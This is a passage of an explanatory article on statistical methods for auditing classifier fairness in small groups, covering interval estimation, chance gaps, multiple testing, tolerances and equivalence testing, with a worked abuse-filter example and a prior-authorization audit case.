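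Anglin also calculated that an auditor needs about 245 positive cases to estimate a true positive rate of 0.80 to within 0.05. That would take about 1,225 messages from group C, where a fifth are abusive, and 2,450 from group B, where a tenth are. Smaller samples give less precise estimates. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) evaluates an early warning system that found 67% of the positive cases in a group of 42 people of unknown gender, with an interval of 44% to 88%.

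F1 is not a simple proportion, so these formulas don't apply to it. The standard approximation, set out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), estimates how much F1 changes with each cell of the confusion matrix and combines the cells' variances. For group C's F1 on the abusive class, it gives 0.667 ± 0.165. The same approach gives weighted F1 a standard error of 0.032, so the gap of −0.025 from the rest has an interval of about −0.09 to +0.04. These figures are rough, since the same paper argues against normal approximations with fewer than a few hundred cases. *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (2023) recommends two adaptations of Wilson's method for test sets of 100 cases or fewer.

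The bootstrap also works for F1, including weighted F1, but it needs a correction. Anglin simulated classifiers for a class that made up 10% of the texts. With 30 to 100 texts, the ordinary percentile bootstrap rarely reached even 90% coverage. Anglin corrects this by adding one imaginary case to each cell of the confusion matrix before resampling, which brought coverage to about 95% in almost all conditions. For group C, the counts become 15, 7, 9 and 73, and the centre of the interval moves from 0.667 to about 0.652.

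Stratifying fixes the group's prevalence at the observed value, although prevalence would vary between samples. This matters for F1, which depends on prevalence, but not for AUC. For group C, the standard error of the abusive-class F1 is 0.084 if prevalence can vary and 0.078 if it can't. The first is appropriate for estimating how much the F1 might differ next month, and the second for comparing groups at a fixed prevalence.

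In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) tested confidence interval methods on 19 models for each of 12 medical image classification tasks. They fitted a smooth distribution to each model's outputs, treated it as the truth, and drew thousands of samples from it to check the intervals. The percentile bootstrap was the most robust method overall, but BCa, a variant that corrects for bias and skew, had better coverage for AUC and F1 in small samples.

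Getting a narrow interval took more data than getting good coverage. In a typical case, AUC needed only about 25 images for 92.5% coverage, but its interval was still more than 0.05 wide with 1,000 images. Metrics that give each class equal weight needed more data for reliable intervals, and balanced accuracy needed about three times as much as accuracy. The worst failures came mostly from test sets with unequal class sizes, which most audit datasets also have.

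### Several records from one person

All these methods assume that the cases are independent, but a filter that misreads someone's slang once will probably misread it again. The design effect measures how much information the auditors lose when people contribute several messages each:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (messages per person − 1)

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in the filter's success that comes from differences between people rather than between one person's messages. If four people wrote group C's 20 abusive messages, five each, and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 3. The 20 messages then give about as much information as 7 independent ones, and the standard error of the true positive rate rises from 0.10 to 0.18.

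A bootstrap can account for correlation between messages from the same person if the auditor draws people instead of messages and keeps each person's messages together. A person drawn twice contributes all their messages twice. Because one person may have written both abusive and acceptable messages, the auditor can't fix the number of each class in advance and may have to discard resamples that contain only one class.

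Anglin simulated both kinds of bootstrap with a modest ρ of about 0.1. When each person contributed about three texts, intervals from the bootstrap that ignored authorship covered the true value about 92% of the time. Resampling whole people, with an imaginary extra person added, raised this to about 95%. With only 20 people and 30 texts each, resampling whole people gave 91.7% coverage, and a two-stage version that draws people and then draws from each person's texts gave 94.7%.

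| Measure | Situation | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | more than 50 cases, classes overlap | DeLong, on the logit scale |
| AUC | 50 or fewer cases, or AUC of 1 | Newcombe, solved for its limits |
| AUC | only one class in the group | none; report as undefined |
| True and false positive rates, accuracy | independent cases | Wilson |
| F1 and weighted F1 | independent cases | bootstrap with one imaginary case per cell |
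| Any of these | several records per person | bootstrap that draws people |

### The chance gap

Even if the filter were equally accurate for every group, the groups' measured scores would almost always differ, because each comes from a finite sample. The chance gap is the average spread in that case.

The gap expected by chance grows with the number of groups, since more groups mean more chances of an extreme result. It also grows as the groups get smaller. The table shows the expected spread in accuracy when every group has a true accuracy of 0.88.

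| Number of groups | 1,000 cases in each group | 5,000 cases divided equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.045 |
| 50 | 0.046 | 0.146 |

An auditor with 5,000 cases and 50 intersections should expect a spread of nearly 0.15 from a classifier that treats everyone alike.

For three groups, the spread is half the sum of the three pairwise differences, so the filter's chance gap can be calculated from the standard errors of those differences. If the true AUC is 0.90 in every group, the standard errors are 0.022 for A and B, 0.048 for A and C, and 0.052 for B and C. A normally distributed error has an average size of 0.80 standard errors. The chance gap is therefore 0.80 × (0.022 + 0.048 + 0.052) / 2 = 0.049, which is only slightly below the observed spread of 0.06.

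*De-biasing "bias" measurement*, by Lum, Zhang and Bower, shows that other measures have the same problem as the spread. They simulated 5,000 people in 5 to 150 equal-sized groups and tested six ways of summarising differences between groups, including the ratio of best to worst and the mean deviation. All six exaggerated the true differences. A model can therefore appear to have a bigger problem with language than with age simply because the data contain 40 languages and 15 age bands.

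They recommend the variance of the groups' scores as a summary, because its bias has an exact formula. On average, the observed variance equals the true variance plus the mean of the groups' squared standard errors, so subtracting that mean corrects it:

corrected variance = observed variance − mean of the squared standard errors

The filter's three AUCs, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.84, have a variance of 0.0012, and the mean of their squared standard errors is 0.0013. Subtracting the second number from the first gives −0.0001. A negative result counts as zero, so the corrected variance is zero. The three scores differ no more than we would expect from sampling error.

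A confidence interval for this variance needs a second correction, because each bootstrap resample contains the chance variation of the original sample and adds its own. For a proportion p measured on n cases, the amount to subtract from each resample's variance estimate is 2p(1 − p)/n − p(1 − p)/n².

Lum and colleagues tested the intervals on 100 groups of 50 people, with a true accuracy of 0.80 in every group. In 1,000 runs, neither the uncorrected interval nor the one with a single correction ever contained the true variance, which was zero. The doubly corrected interval contained it in 99.7% of runs. When true accuracy varied from 0.1 to 0.9 across the groups, the uncorrected interval contained the true variance in 15% of runs, the singly corrected one in 68% and the doubly corrected one in 95%.

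They then reanalysed the Adult income data, 1994 US census records on 48,842 people that fairness researchers often use. They trained a model to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 and compared its results across five racial groups, eight age bands and their 40 combinations. Some groups were tiny; the oldest age band had about 15 people, or 0.1% of the test set. The uncorrected intervals showed clear differences in the true positive rate by race and by age, but the doubly corrected intervals included zero. The model may still have served some groups worse than others, but the researchers could not establish this from the test data.

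### Estimating the chance gap by resampling

An ordinary bootstrap inflates the spread further, because resampling adds noise and a spread can't be negative. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) gives an example with three gender groups in synthetic data, where the shares of positive decisions differed by 0.010 but the bootstrapped differences averaged 0.024. On the Adult data, it reports a true positive rate gap by race of 0.275, with an interval of 0.221 to 0.447. Such an interval will practically never reach zero, even when there is no real gap, so a lower end above zero is not evidence of one.

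The auditor solves this by recentring, which means measuring only how far each resampled score moves from the group's own observed score. This removes any real difference between the groups and leaves the noise.

1. Compute the metric for each group on the full test data.
2. Resample each group separately, keeping its size. For AUC, draw positives and negatives separately. If people contributed several records, draw people.
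3. Recompute the metric for each group and subtract the group's value from step 1.
4. Take the largest of these deviations minus the smallest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 2,000 times. The average is the chance gap.

For the filter, this would give somewhat more than 0.049, because group C's scores vary more at its observed AUC of 0.84 than they would at 0.90. Standard errors from the Hanley–McNeil formula would give about 0.057. The same procedure works for weighted F1, which has no simple formula for its standard error.

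The recentred bootstrap underestimates the chance gap when a group has an AUC of exactly 1, because that group's AUC is the same in every resample. It is also a poor basis for a significance test. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) compared it with a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the group labels and recalculates the gap, divided each time by its standard error. The permutation test's p-values were considerably more accurate when both groups had a true positive rate of 90%. It is therefore best to use the recentred bootstrap to describe how large a spread chance produces and a permutation test to judge whether a particular gap is real.

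Subtracting the chance gap from the observed spread overcorrects when real differences are large, because noise then adds little to the spread. Reporting the two numbers side by side avoids this.

### Many comparisons at once

A test at the 5% level has a one in twenty chance of flagging a group for which the classifier is as accurate as it is for the rest. With 15 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 54%. Three corrections are common, and they can flag different groups from the same results. The table shows the cut-off each correction applies to the p-values of five groups, sorted from smallest to largest.

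| Group's p-value | Bonferroni | Holm–Bonferroni | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.400 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| **Groups flagged** | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Bonferroni, which Bissoto and colleagues used, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Holm–Bonferroni, which Sutariya and Petersen used, goes through the p-values from smallest to largest, relaxing the cut-off after each significant result and stopping at the first non-significant one. It limits the chance of any false alarm just as well and flags at least as many groups, so there is little reason to prefer plain Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg uses the same order, finds the last p-value below its cut-off, and flags that group and all those before it. It limits the expected share of false alarms among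 the flagged groups rather than the chance of having any, which suits a first screening, where a false alarm only leads to a closer look.

Any correction for multiple comparisons makes small groups harder to assess. If there were 15 groups, a Bonferroni correction would raise the AUC gap needed for significance in group C from 0.11 to 0.17.

Another way to limit the burden is to run fewer tests, as comparing each group with the rest already does. Sutariya and Petersen do something similar for intersections, but they compare each one with a "complementary" group that differs on every attribute. Women under 25 are compared with men aged 25 or over, which leaves out older women and younger men. This comparison group is narrower than the rest, so a gap can look larger or smaller depending on how the filter treats the people left out. In their chest X-ray case study, the rate at which the model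 correctly recognised healthy patients differed significantly between racial groups but AUC did not, which is a familiar pattern.

### How large a gap an audit can detect

A non-significant result means little unless the audit could have found a gap of a size that matters. Roy and colleagues examined this with synthetic records for 16 diseases, 12,000 patients each, in which they knew the true disparities. For each attribute they computed a minimum detectable difference, the smallest gap that a test would find 80% of the time:

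minimum detectable difference = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of positive cases in the attribute's smallest group, and p is a reference rate, set at 0.30. Each attribute's disparity is the largest difference between any two of its groups in either the true or the false positive rate.

| Attribute | Average disparity | Positives in smallest group | Minimum detectable difference | Diseases with a significant disparity |
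|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 0.509 | 39 | 0.29 | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 0.274 | 9 | 0.60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 0.185 | 123 | 0.16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 0.113 | 30 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 0.034 | 149 | 0.15 | 0 of 16 |
| Race and insurance combined | 0.703 | 3 | 1.02 | not tested |

Race had a larger disparity than food security but reached significance less often, because its smallest group had only nine positives. Across the 15 single attributes, the rank correlation between the size of the disparity and the number of significant results was only 0.56. Dividing each disparity by its minimum detectable difference raised the correlation to 0.78. For age, the data couldn't distinguish a fair model from one with a disparity of 0.3. The largest disparity came from combining race with insurance, where the smallest group had three positives and the minimum detectable difference exceeded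 1, the largest gap possible.

A disparity smaller than the minimum detectable difference can still be statistically significant. The observed disparity was below that minimum for 12 of the 15 attributes, yet seven of those 12 had significant disparities for all 16 diseases. One likely reason is that the significance tests pooled three simulated cohorts. Another is that the largest disparity need not involve the smallest group.

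The formula also assumes that both groups are as small as the smaller one, which is too pessimistic when comparing one group with the rest. It gives 0.41 for group C's 20 abusive messages. Accounting for the 900 abusive messages outside the group, and using the rest's true positive rate of 0.80, lowers this to roughly 0.25. The observed gap of 0.10 is well below both figures.

If a group is too small, even the most extreme result is not statistically significant. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated the minimum size for comparing the share of people who receive a favourable decision. If 90% of the population is refused, a group in which everyone is refused needs at least 35 members for that to be significant evidence of a disadvantage. If half the population is refused, nine refusals in a group of ten are enough.

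*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) builds on this work with a measure called "significant excess", the part of a gap that remains after subtracting what noise can explain. It is zero whenever the interval includes zero. This is reasonable for penalising a model for unfairness during training, but in an audit report it would give group C the same score as a group with ample evidence of equal treatment.

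### What to do instead of dropping small groups

Auditors often leave out groups below a minimum size or merge them into "other". On the Adult data, *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* excluded two racial groups with 311 and 271 people, and the largest gap in the share of positive decisions fell from 0.330 to 0.288 with no change to the model. Some of that reduction may come from removing noise, but the audit also no longer checks how the model treats those two groups.

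In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) object to rules that make a model look fairer when there is less data on a group. They mainly criticize Kearns and colleagues' proposal to weight each group's gap by its population share. With a limit of 0.01 on the weighted gap, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, even if the model is wrong about every member. Collecting more data on such a group can turn a pass into a fail, which gives developers a reason not to collect it. The same objection applies to a minimum group size, unless the report lists the excluded groups as unassessed.

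The best way to reduce the uncertainty is to label more data. If the auditors labelled another 400 randomly chosen messages from group C, and a fifth were abusive, the standard error of its AUC would fall from 0.048 to 0.021, the same as group B's. The messages have to be chosen at random, because labelling only those the filter flagged would leave out the abuse it failed to flag and make the true positive rate look too high.

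If new labels are too expensive, the auditors can pool several years or sites. Five yearly samples like the present one would give the same precision. But the filter or the way people write may have changed over that time, and the pooled figure would then not describe any actual version of the filter. Auditors should check that the yearly results show no trend. They should also compute the AUC separately for each year and average the results, so that messages scored by different versions of the filter are not ranked against each other. When resampling, they should still treat someone who appears in several years as one person.

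A third approach borrows information from other groups. In partial pooling, each group's estimate is a compromise between its own result and the average:

pooled estimate = w × group's own result + (1 − w) × average

w = τ² / (τ² + squared standard error)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true scores. A large group has a small standard error, so w is close to 1 and the estimate stays near the group's own result. If the average AUC is 0.90 and τ is 0.03, then w is 0.21 for group C, and its estimated AUC moves from 0.84 to 0.89.

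Partial pooling tends to make estimates more accurate on average. *Model-based metrics* (2021) found that it gave much narrower intervals for small groups in many settings, and often more accurate estimates. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates for groups of fewer than 25 people. *SureMap* (2024) estimates all the groups' scores jointly and evaluates the result by the average error over groups.

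Partial pooling can reduce the average error over all groups while increasing it for the one group that differs, which is the group an audit most needs to find. If the filter's true AUC for group C were 0.78, partial pooling with the same weight would typically give an estimate of about 0.87, and a gap of 0.12 would look like one of 0.03. The estimates also depend heavily on the choice of τ. The corrected variance of the filter's three AUCs is zero, and an auditor who used that for τ² would give all three groups the same estimate.

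Pooled intervals can be too narrow as well. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) simulated school test results for racial groups within US states. A standard hierarchical Bayesian model pulls small groups towards the mean in this way, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only 72% of the time. A model that borrows information more cautiously had better coverage but less precise estimates.

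Bayesian methods can estimate a group's rate without using data from other groups. For small groups, Ferrara and colleagues start from a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, and update it with the group's own counts. For group C's true positive rate, a flat prior gives an interval of about 0.48 to 0.85, nearly the same as Wilson's. An auditor who uses partial pooling should report the group's own result and interval next to the pooled one, so that readers can see how much the estimate depends on messages from other groups.

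## Deciding how large a spread is tolerable

A confidence interval shows how large a gap might be, but auditors need to decide how large a gap they will tolerate before they see the results. Most published tolerances are round numbers with little explanation.

### Where current tolerances come from

Adisa (2026), in *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction*, tested a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The paper limited the difference between groups to 0.05 for AUC and 0.10 for false negative rate, the share of returning patients that the model misses. It gives no reason for either limit. Across 16 groups and 62,285 admissions, the largest gaps were 0.030 in AUC and 0.034 in false negative rate, so the model passed.

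However, the paper reports no intervals for the groups. The AUC gap of 0.030 is between Medicaid patients and 1,737 patients with "other" insurance. If 18% of each group returned to hospital, as in the whole test set, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives this gap a 95% interval of about −0.01 to 0.07, which extends past the limit.

In *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, the researchers accept a loss of up to 0.02 in overall AUC when they retrain a model to narrow the gap between groups. This margin is not a limit on the gap itself. They call it a convention, not a clinical threshold, and say they chose it to be no smaller than the variation between training runs. That variation is about 0.03 in their chest X-ray results, so the margin doesn't meet this condition.

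A limit of five percentage points is common for error rates. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, describe it as the smallest difference that matters in their company's workflow, but don't explain how they arrived at it. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the same figure in an example with COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. They flag any group whose false positive rate is more than five points above average.

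The four-fifths rule comes from 1978 US federal guidelines on hiring. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most selected group's rate, enforcement agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. The rule compares selection rates and doesn't measure whether the selections are correct. The abuse filter flags 24% of group A's messages and 17% of group B's, a ratio of 0.71, so it fails the rule even though its error rates are the same for both groups. If the auditors instead count the messages it lets through, the ratio is 0.92 and the filter passes.

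Applying the rule to AUC would be far too lenient. If the best group had an AUC of 0.90, another group could have 0.72 and still pass. If the best group had 0.625, a group whose scores were random would pass.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) tests insurance prices against the 80% ratio and a 5% price gap from a draft Colorado regulation, but neither limit concerns accuracy.

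| Source | What the limit applies to | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adisa | AUC gap between groups | 0.05 | none given |
| Adisa | false negative rate gap | 0.10 | none given |
| *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* | loss of overall AUC after retraining | 0.02 | variation between runs |
| Selvaraj and colleagues | error rate gap | 5 points | smallest difference that matters in the workflow |
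| Cherian and Candès | false positive rate above average | 5 points | worked example |
| Four-fifths rule | ratio of selection rates | 0.80 | US hiring guidelines |

### What the law requires

Neither the EU's AI Act nor New York City's Local Law 144 sets a maximum gap in accuracy. The AI Act does require developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to document performance by group. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, the documentation must include "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons", the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts, and an explanation of why the performance metrics are appropriate. According to its *Article 13* page, the instructions for users must also give performance for specific groups "when appropriate".

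These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the law firm CMS, an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems inside products that EU safety law already regulates.

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Employers who use automated tools to make or substantially assist hiring and promotion decisions must commission an independent audit each year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two, by dividing the group's selection rate by the rate for the most selected group. For tools that produce scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require the auditor to check whether the tool's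 decisions are correct. The auditor may also leave out any category with less than 2% of the data. Group C, with 100 of 5,100 messages (1.96%), would fall just below that threshold.

### Working back from harm

Since the law supplies no number, the best justification for a tolerance is the harm it permits. One way to measure this is to ask how many more people or cases per 1,000 would suffer an error if a group were exactly at the limit. For missed cases:

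extra missed cases per 1,000 = 1,000 × prevalence × gap in true positive rate

With 18% of patients returning to hospital, Adisa's limit of 0.10 allows the model to miss 18 more patients per 1,000 in one group than in another. A hospital can judge whether that is acceptable more easily than it can judge a spread of 0.10.

The same tolerance allows very different amounts of harm on different metrics. The table starts from group A's results, at 20% prevalence, and makes each metric 0.05 worse. The AUC row uses the normal distributions from the earlier examples, so it is only a rough guide to the filter.

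| Metric | Change | Extra errors per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.80 to 0.75 | 10 missed |
| AUC, same false positive rate | 0.90 to 0.85 | about 26 missed |
| False positive rate | 0.10 to 0.15 | 40 wrongly flagged |
| Weighted F1, same false positive rate | 0.88 to 0.83 | about 45 missed |
| Accuracy | 0.88 to 0.83 | 50 of either kind |

With a tolerance of 0.05 in weighted F1, the filter could find only 57% of a group's abuse instead of 80% and still pass. Anyone who chose 0.05 for every metric would therefore be much stricter about some errors than others, probably without meaning to.

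It is better to decide first how many extra errors are tolerable. Suppose the platform, after consulting its users, decides that no group should have more than 10 extra missed messages or 20 extra wrong flags per 1,000 messages. If 20% of messages are abusive, the tolerance is 0.05 for the true positive rate and 0.025 for the false positive rate. The AUC tolerance would be about 0.02. In group B, where only 10% of messages are abusive, 10 extra missed messages would be a gap of 0.10 in the true positive rate. That may be too lenient for the people who receive the abuse, since each abusive message would be much more likely to get through. The auditors therefore need to decide whether to count harm per 1,000 messages or per 1,000 abusive messages.

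The two kinds of error also differ in seriousness. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, reviewed 41 papers and found 62 fairness metrics, but only one that measured clinical usefulness. It is subgroup net benefit, which subtracts the harm of false positives from the benefit of true positives:

net benefit = (TP − w × FP) / all cases

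The weight w is the harm of one false positive relative to the benefit of one true positive. If four wrong flags are as bad as one missed abusive message, w is 0.25. The filter's net benefit is then 140 per 1,000 messages for group A and 120 for group C, which has the same prevalence. Group B's is 57.5, mostly because it has half as much abuse to find. Net benefit is therefore fair to compare only between groups of similar prevalence.

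### A minimum for the worst-served group

A tolerance limits the difference between groups, so a classifier that works badly for everyone can meet it. Suppose one filter has an AUC of 0.95 for most users and 0.89 for group C, and a second has 0.80 and 0.78. With a tolerance of 0.05, the second passes and the first fails, although the first is better for both groups.

In the medical imaging study, one model achieved a very small gap between skin types, but only by lowering overall AUC more than the allowed margin of 0.02. The researchers therefore counted a narrower gap as an improvement only if overall AUC stayed within that margin. This rule limits the loss in overall AUC, but a single group's AUC could still fall by more than 0.02.

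An absolute minimum, or floor, for every group covers that case. A sensible floor is the performance people would get without the classifier. If human moderators find 60% of the abuse in group C's language, a filter that replaces them should find at least as much. The filter found 14 of 20 abusive messages, with an interval of 0.48 to 0.85, so the auditors can't yet tell whether it meets that floor. The tolerance is still needed, because one group could be at the floor while another was far above it.

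### Differences, ratios and ratios of errors

Whether a classifier passes can depend on how the tolerance is defined. Suppose a classifier is right for 98% of one group and 96% of another. The scores differ by only 0.02 and their ratio is 0.98, but the second group has twice the error rate. The next table applies three rules to this case and two others. The rules allow a difference of at most 0.05, a ratio of scores of at least 0.80, and a ratio of error rates of at most 1.25.

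| Scores | Difference | Ratio of scores | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 and 0.96 | 0.02, pass | 0.98, pass | 2.00, **fail** |
| 0.60 and 0.54 | 0.06, **fail** | 0.90, pass | 1.15, pass |
| 0.16 and 0.12 | 0.04, pass | 0.75, **fail** | 1.05, pass |

Rules based on score ratios, error ratios and differences can flag different pairs of scores. When scores are high, ratios of scores are lenient, and ratios of errors are strict because a small number of errors is easy to double. Differences correspond directly to extra errors per 1,000, so they are the best basis for a tolerance based on harm. When errors are rare, the ratio of errors is worth reporting too. For a classifier used on millions of people, 20 extra errors per 1,000 is a lot of errors, and the people affected would reasonably want to know that their risk was double.

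### Showing that a gap is small

The usual significance test is the wrong test for passing a classifier, because it only checks whether the data rule out a gap of exactly zero. The filter's AUC for group C is 0.06 below its AUC for the rest, with a standard error of 0.058, so the difference is not significant. An auditor who passed the filter on this basis would be passing it because the group is small.

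Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) do something similar in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, issuing a "certificate of fairness" whenever the confidence interval for the gap contains zero. Under that rule, the filter would get a certificate for group C, and an even smaller sample would make one easier to get.

With plenty of data, the opposite mistake is to treat a gap as too large because its interval excludes zero. Group B's weighted F1 is 0.019 above the rest, with a 90% interval of about 0.003 to 0.034. That interval excludes zero but lies entirely within a tolerance of 0.05. The gap comes only from group B's lower prevalence.

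Huang and Hooker recommend equivalence testing, which the statistician Donald Schuirmann introduced in 1987 to help regulators judge whether two versions of a drug behave alike. The test starts by assuming that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, and the data have to disprove this. The classifier's developers therefore bear the burden of proof. The method consists of two one-sided tests:

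1. Add the tolerance to the observed gap and divide by the standard error. A result above 1.645 shows that the group is not worse than the rest by the tolerance or more.
2. Subtract the observed gap from the tolerance and divide by the standard error. A result above 1.645 shows that the group is not better than the rest by the tolerance or more.
3. Pass the group only if both results are above 1.645.

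Each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a group whose true gap is right at the limit. A group passes both tests exactly when the 90% confidence interval for its gap lies entirely inside the tolerance.

Group B's AUC gap is about 0.001, with a standard error of 0.022. Its two results are 2.3 and 2.2, so it passes. Group C's are −0.2 and 1.9, so the filter is evidently not much better for group C than for everyone else, but it could be much worse.

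### Certifying that a gap is too large

Failing an equivalence test doesn't prove that a gap exceeds the tolerance. That needs a separate test, and Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, propose one. It tests for a gap in one direction, chosen in advance, and works like this:

1. Choose a possible value for the true gap. Give each case in the group a weight so that the weighted gap equals that value, keeping the weights as equal as possible. The more unequal they have to be, the worse the value fits the data.
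2. Find the best fit among gaps from zero up to the tolerance, and the best fit among all gaps from zero up.
3. Take twice the logarithm of the ratio of the second fit to the first. If this is above 2.71, declare a violation.

If the observed gap is within the tolerance, the two fits are the same and the result is zero. When the true gap equals the tolerance, the chance of wrongly declaring that it exceeds the tolerance is 5% in a large sample, and smaller gaps make this error less likely. The method also gives a lower bound on the true gap, which is the largest gap that the data can establish.

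In large samples, this is nearly the same as checking whether the lower end of a 90% interval is above the tolerance. The method has an advantage in small samples with skewed data. In a simulation with 26 groups of about 38 cases each, all of them 0.10 beyond the tolerance, it identified 60% of the violations, while an ordinary one-sided t-test identified 28%. The two methods' results were much closer with normally distributed data.

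The paper also offers more sensitive versions for early warning, which raise many more false alarms. When all 26 groups were exactly at the tolerance, the most sensitive version wrongly flagged at least one group in 90% of simulated audits, compared with 5% for the formal test. An alert from these versions is a reason to collect more data, but it isn't enough to conclude that a group exceeds the tolerance.

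The paper's example uses 2,174 Black and white defendants whom COMPAS labelled as likely to reoffend. The label was right more often for Black defendants, and the method's 90% lower bound on the gap was 2.51 percentage points. A tolerance of one point therefore counts as violated and a tolerance of three points does not, though the true gap could still exceed three points.

The bound of 2.51 is probably too high, because the method treats the comparison figure as if it had almost no sampling error, when here it is an estimate from the white defendants in the same data. Cherian and Candès resample both figures and get a bound of 1.87 points. The problem matters less when auditors compare a small group with a very large rest. The method also needs a metric that is an average over single cases, such as accuracy or the true positive rate, so it doesn't work for AUC or F1. For those, auditors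 can use the ends of a confidence interval.

### Three verdicts

Putting the two kinds of test together gives three possible verdicts:

- **Within tolerance:** the whole 90% interval lies inside the tolerance.
- **Outside tolerance:** the whole interval lies beyond it, on one side.
- **Cannot tell:** the interval crosses a limit.

Huang and Hooker call the third verdict "Insufficient Information" and stress that it is not a pass. It should lead to more data collection or to a step the auditors agreed on in advance, such as human review of that group's cases until the next audit.

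The 90% interval for the difference between group C's AUC and everyone else's runs from about −0.16 to +0.04. With a tolerance of 0.05, the verdict is "cannot tell". A sample of 100 messages was too small for group C to pass. Even if the filter had scored the same AUC for group C as for everyone else, the interval would have extended 0.08 on each side of zero. To fail, group C would have needed an AUC below about 0.74.

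The auditors can work out in advance how much data they need for a pass. For an 80% chance of passing when the true gap is zero, the standard error must be at most the tolerance divided by 2.93. The divisor is the sum of 1.645, the critical value for the tests, and 1.28, which leaves a 10% chance of failing on each side. The table uses the filter's existing 5,000 messages as the rest, and assumes a true AUC of 0.90 for both the group and the rest and a prevalence of 20% in the group.

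| Tolerance in AUC | Abusive messages needed | Acceptable messages needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 40 | 160 |
| 0.05 | 185 | 740 |
| 0.03 | about 800 | about 3,200 |
| 0.02 | not achievable | not achievable |

The auditors can't use a tolerance of 0.02 because the rest has only 900 abusive messages. The uncertainty in the rest's AUC keeps the chance of passing just below 80%, however many messages they label from group C. With a tolerance of 0.05, they would need about 185 abusive messages from group C if there were no true gap, but about 540 if the filter's AUC really were 0.02 lower for that group. If they care only whether group C is worse off, they can drop the second test and need only about 126 when there is no true gap.

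Estimating the true positive rate takes even more data. For a tolerance of 0.05, group C would need about 1,400 abusive messages. Auditors who can't collect that many should report that they can't tell whether the gap is within the tolerance, rather than widen the tolerance to get a pass, because the harm from a gap doesn't depend on the size of the test set.

If the classifier passes only when every group tests within tolerance, no correction for multiple tests is needed, because any group at or beyond the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test. Declaring violations does need a correction. Cherian and Candès audited 58 combinations of race, sex and age in the COMPAS data and limited the expected share of flags that were false to 10%. Requiring every group to pass also means that fair classifiers often won't pass. If three groups each have an independent 80% chance of passing,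 all three pass 51% of the time.

### Anterior's audit of its own software

Anterior sells software for prior authorization, the process in which US health insurers decide whether to cover a treatment before a patient receives it. The software reads the patient's records and the insurer's rules, then either recommends approval or passes the case to a human reviewer. Selvaraj and colleagues compared its recommendations with nurses' decisions on 7,166 cases under 27 sets of rules. Counting any disagreement as an error, they found 230 false approvals and 203 unnecessary referrals, an error rate of 6.0%.

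They compared error rates rather than approval rates, because medical need differs between groups. A comparison passed if the 95% interval for the difference was within five percentage points of zero. This is slightly stricter than the usual equivalence test, which uses a 90% interval.

| Comparison | Cases | Error rates | 95% interval for the gap, in points | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 6,505 | 5.8%, 6.3% | −1.74 to 0.65 | 1.00 |
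| Ages 22–50 and 51 or over | 6,786 | 5.8%, 6.3% | −1.69 to 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Non-white and white | 920 | 6.7%, 7.3% | −4.82 to 3.68 | 0.51 |
| Lower and higher income, judged by type of insurance | 1,929 | 5.9%, 5.7% | −2.55 to 2.83 | 0.88 |

Power here is the chance that an ordinary significance test would detect a true gap of five points. The researchers adjusted for the mix of insurers' rules in each group, since some rules produce more errors than others. The results for sex, age and income stayed within the tolerance.

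The result for race was inconclusive. The records stated the patient's race in only about 13% of cases, and only 164 of those patients were non-white. The unadjusted interval just fits inside the tolerance, but the three main adjusted intervals extend past it, the widest from −5.01 to 5.69. Low power was another reason not to declare a pass. Converted roughly to 90% intervals, all three adjusted results would fit, though one only barely. Selvaraj and colleagues were still right to be cautious, because the patients whose records mention race may differ from the rest, and a single "non-white" category could hide poor performance for one group within it.

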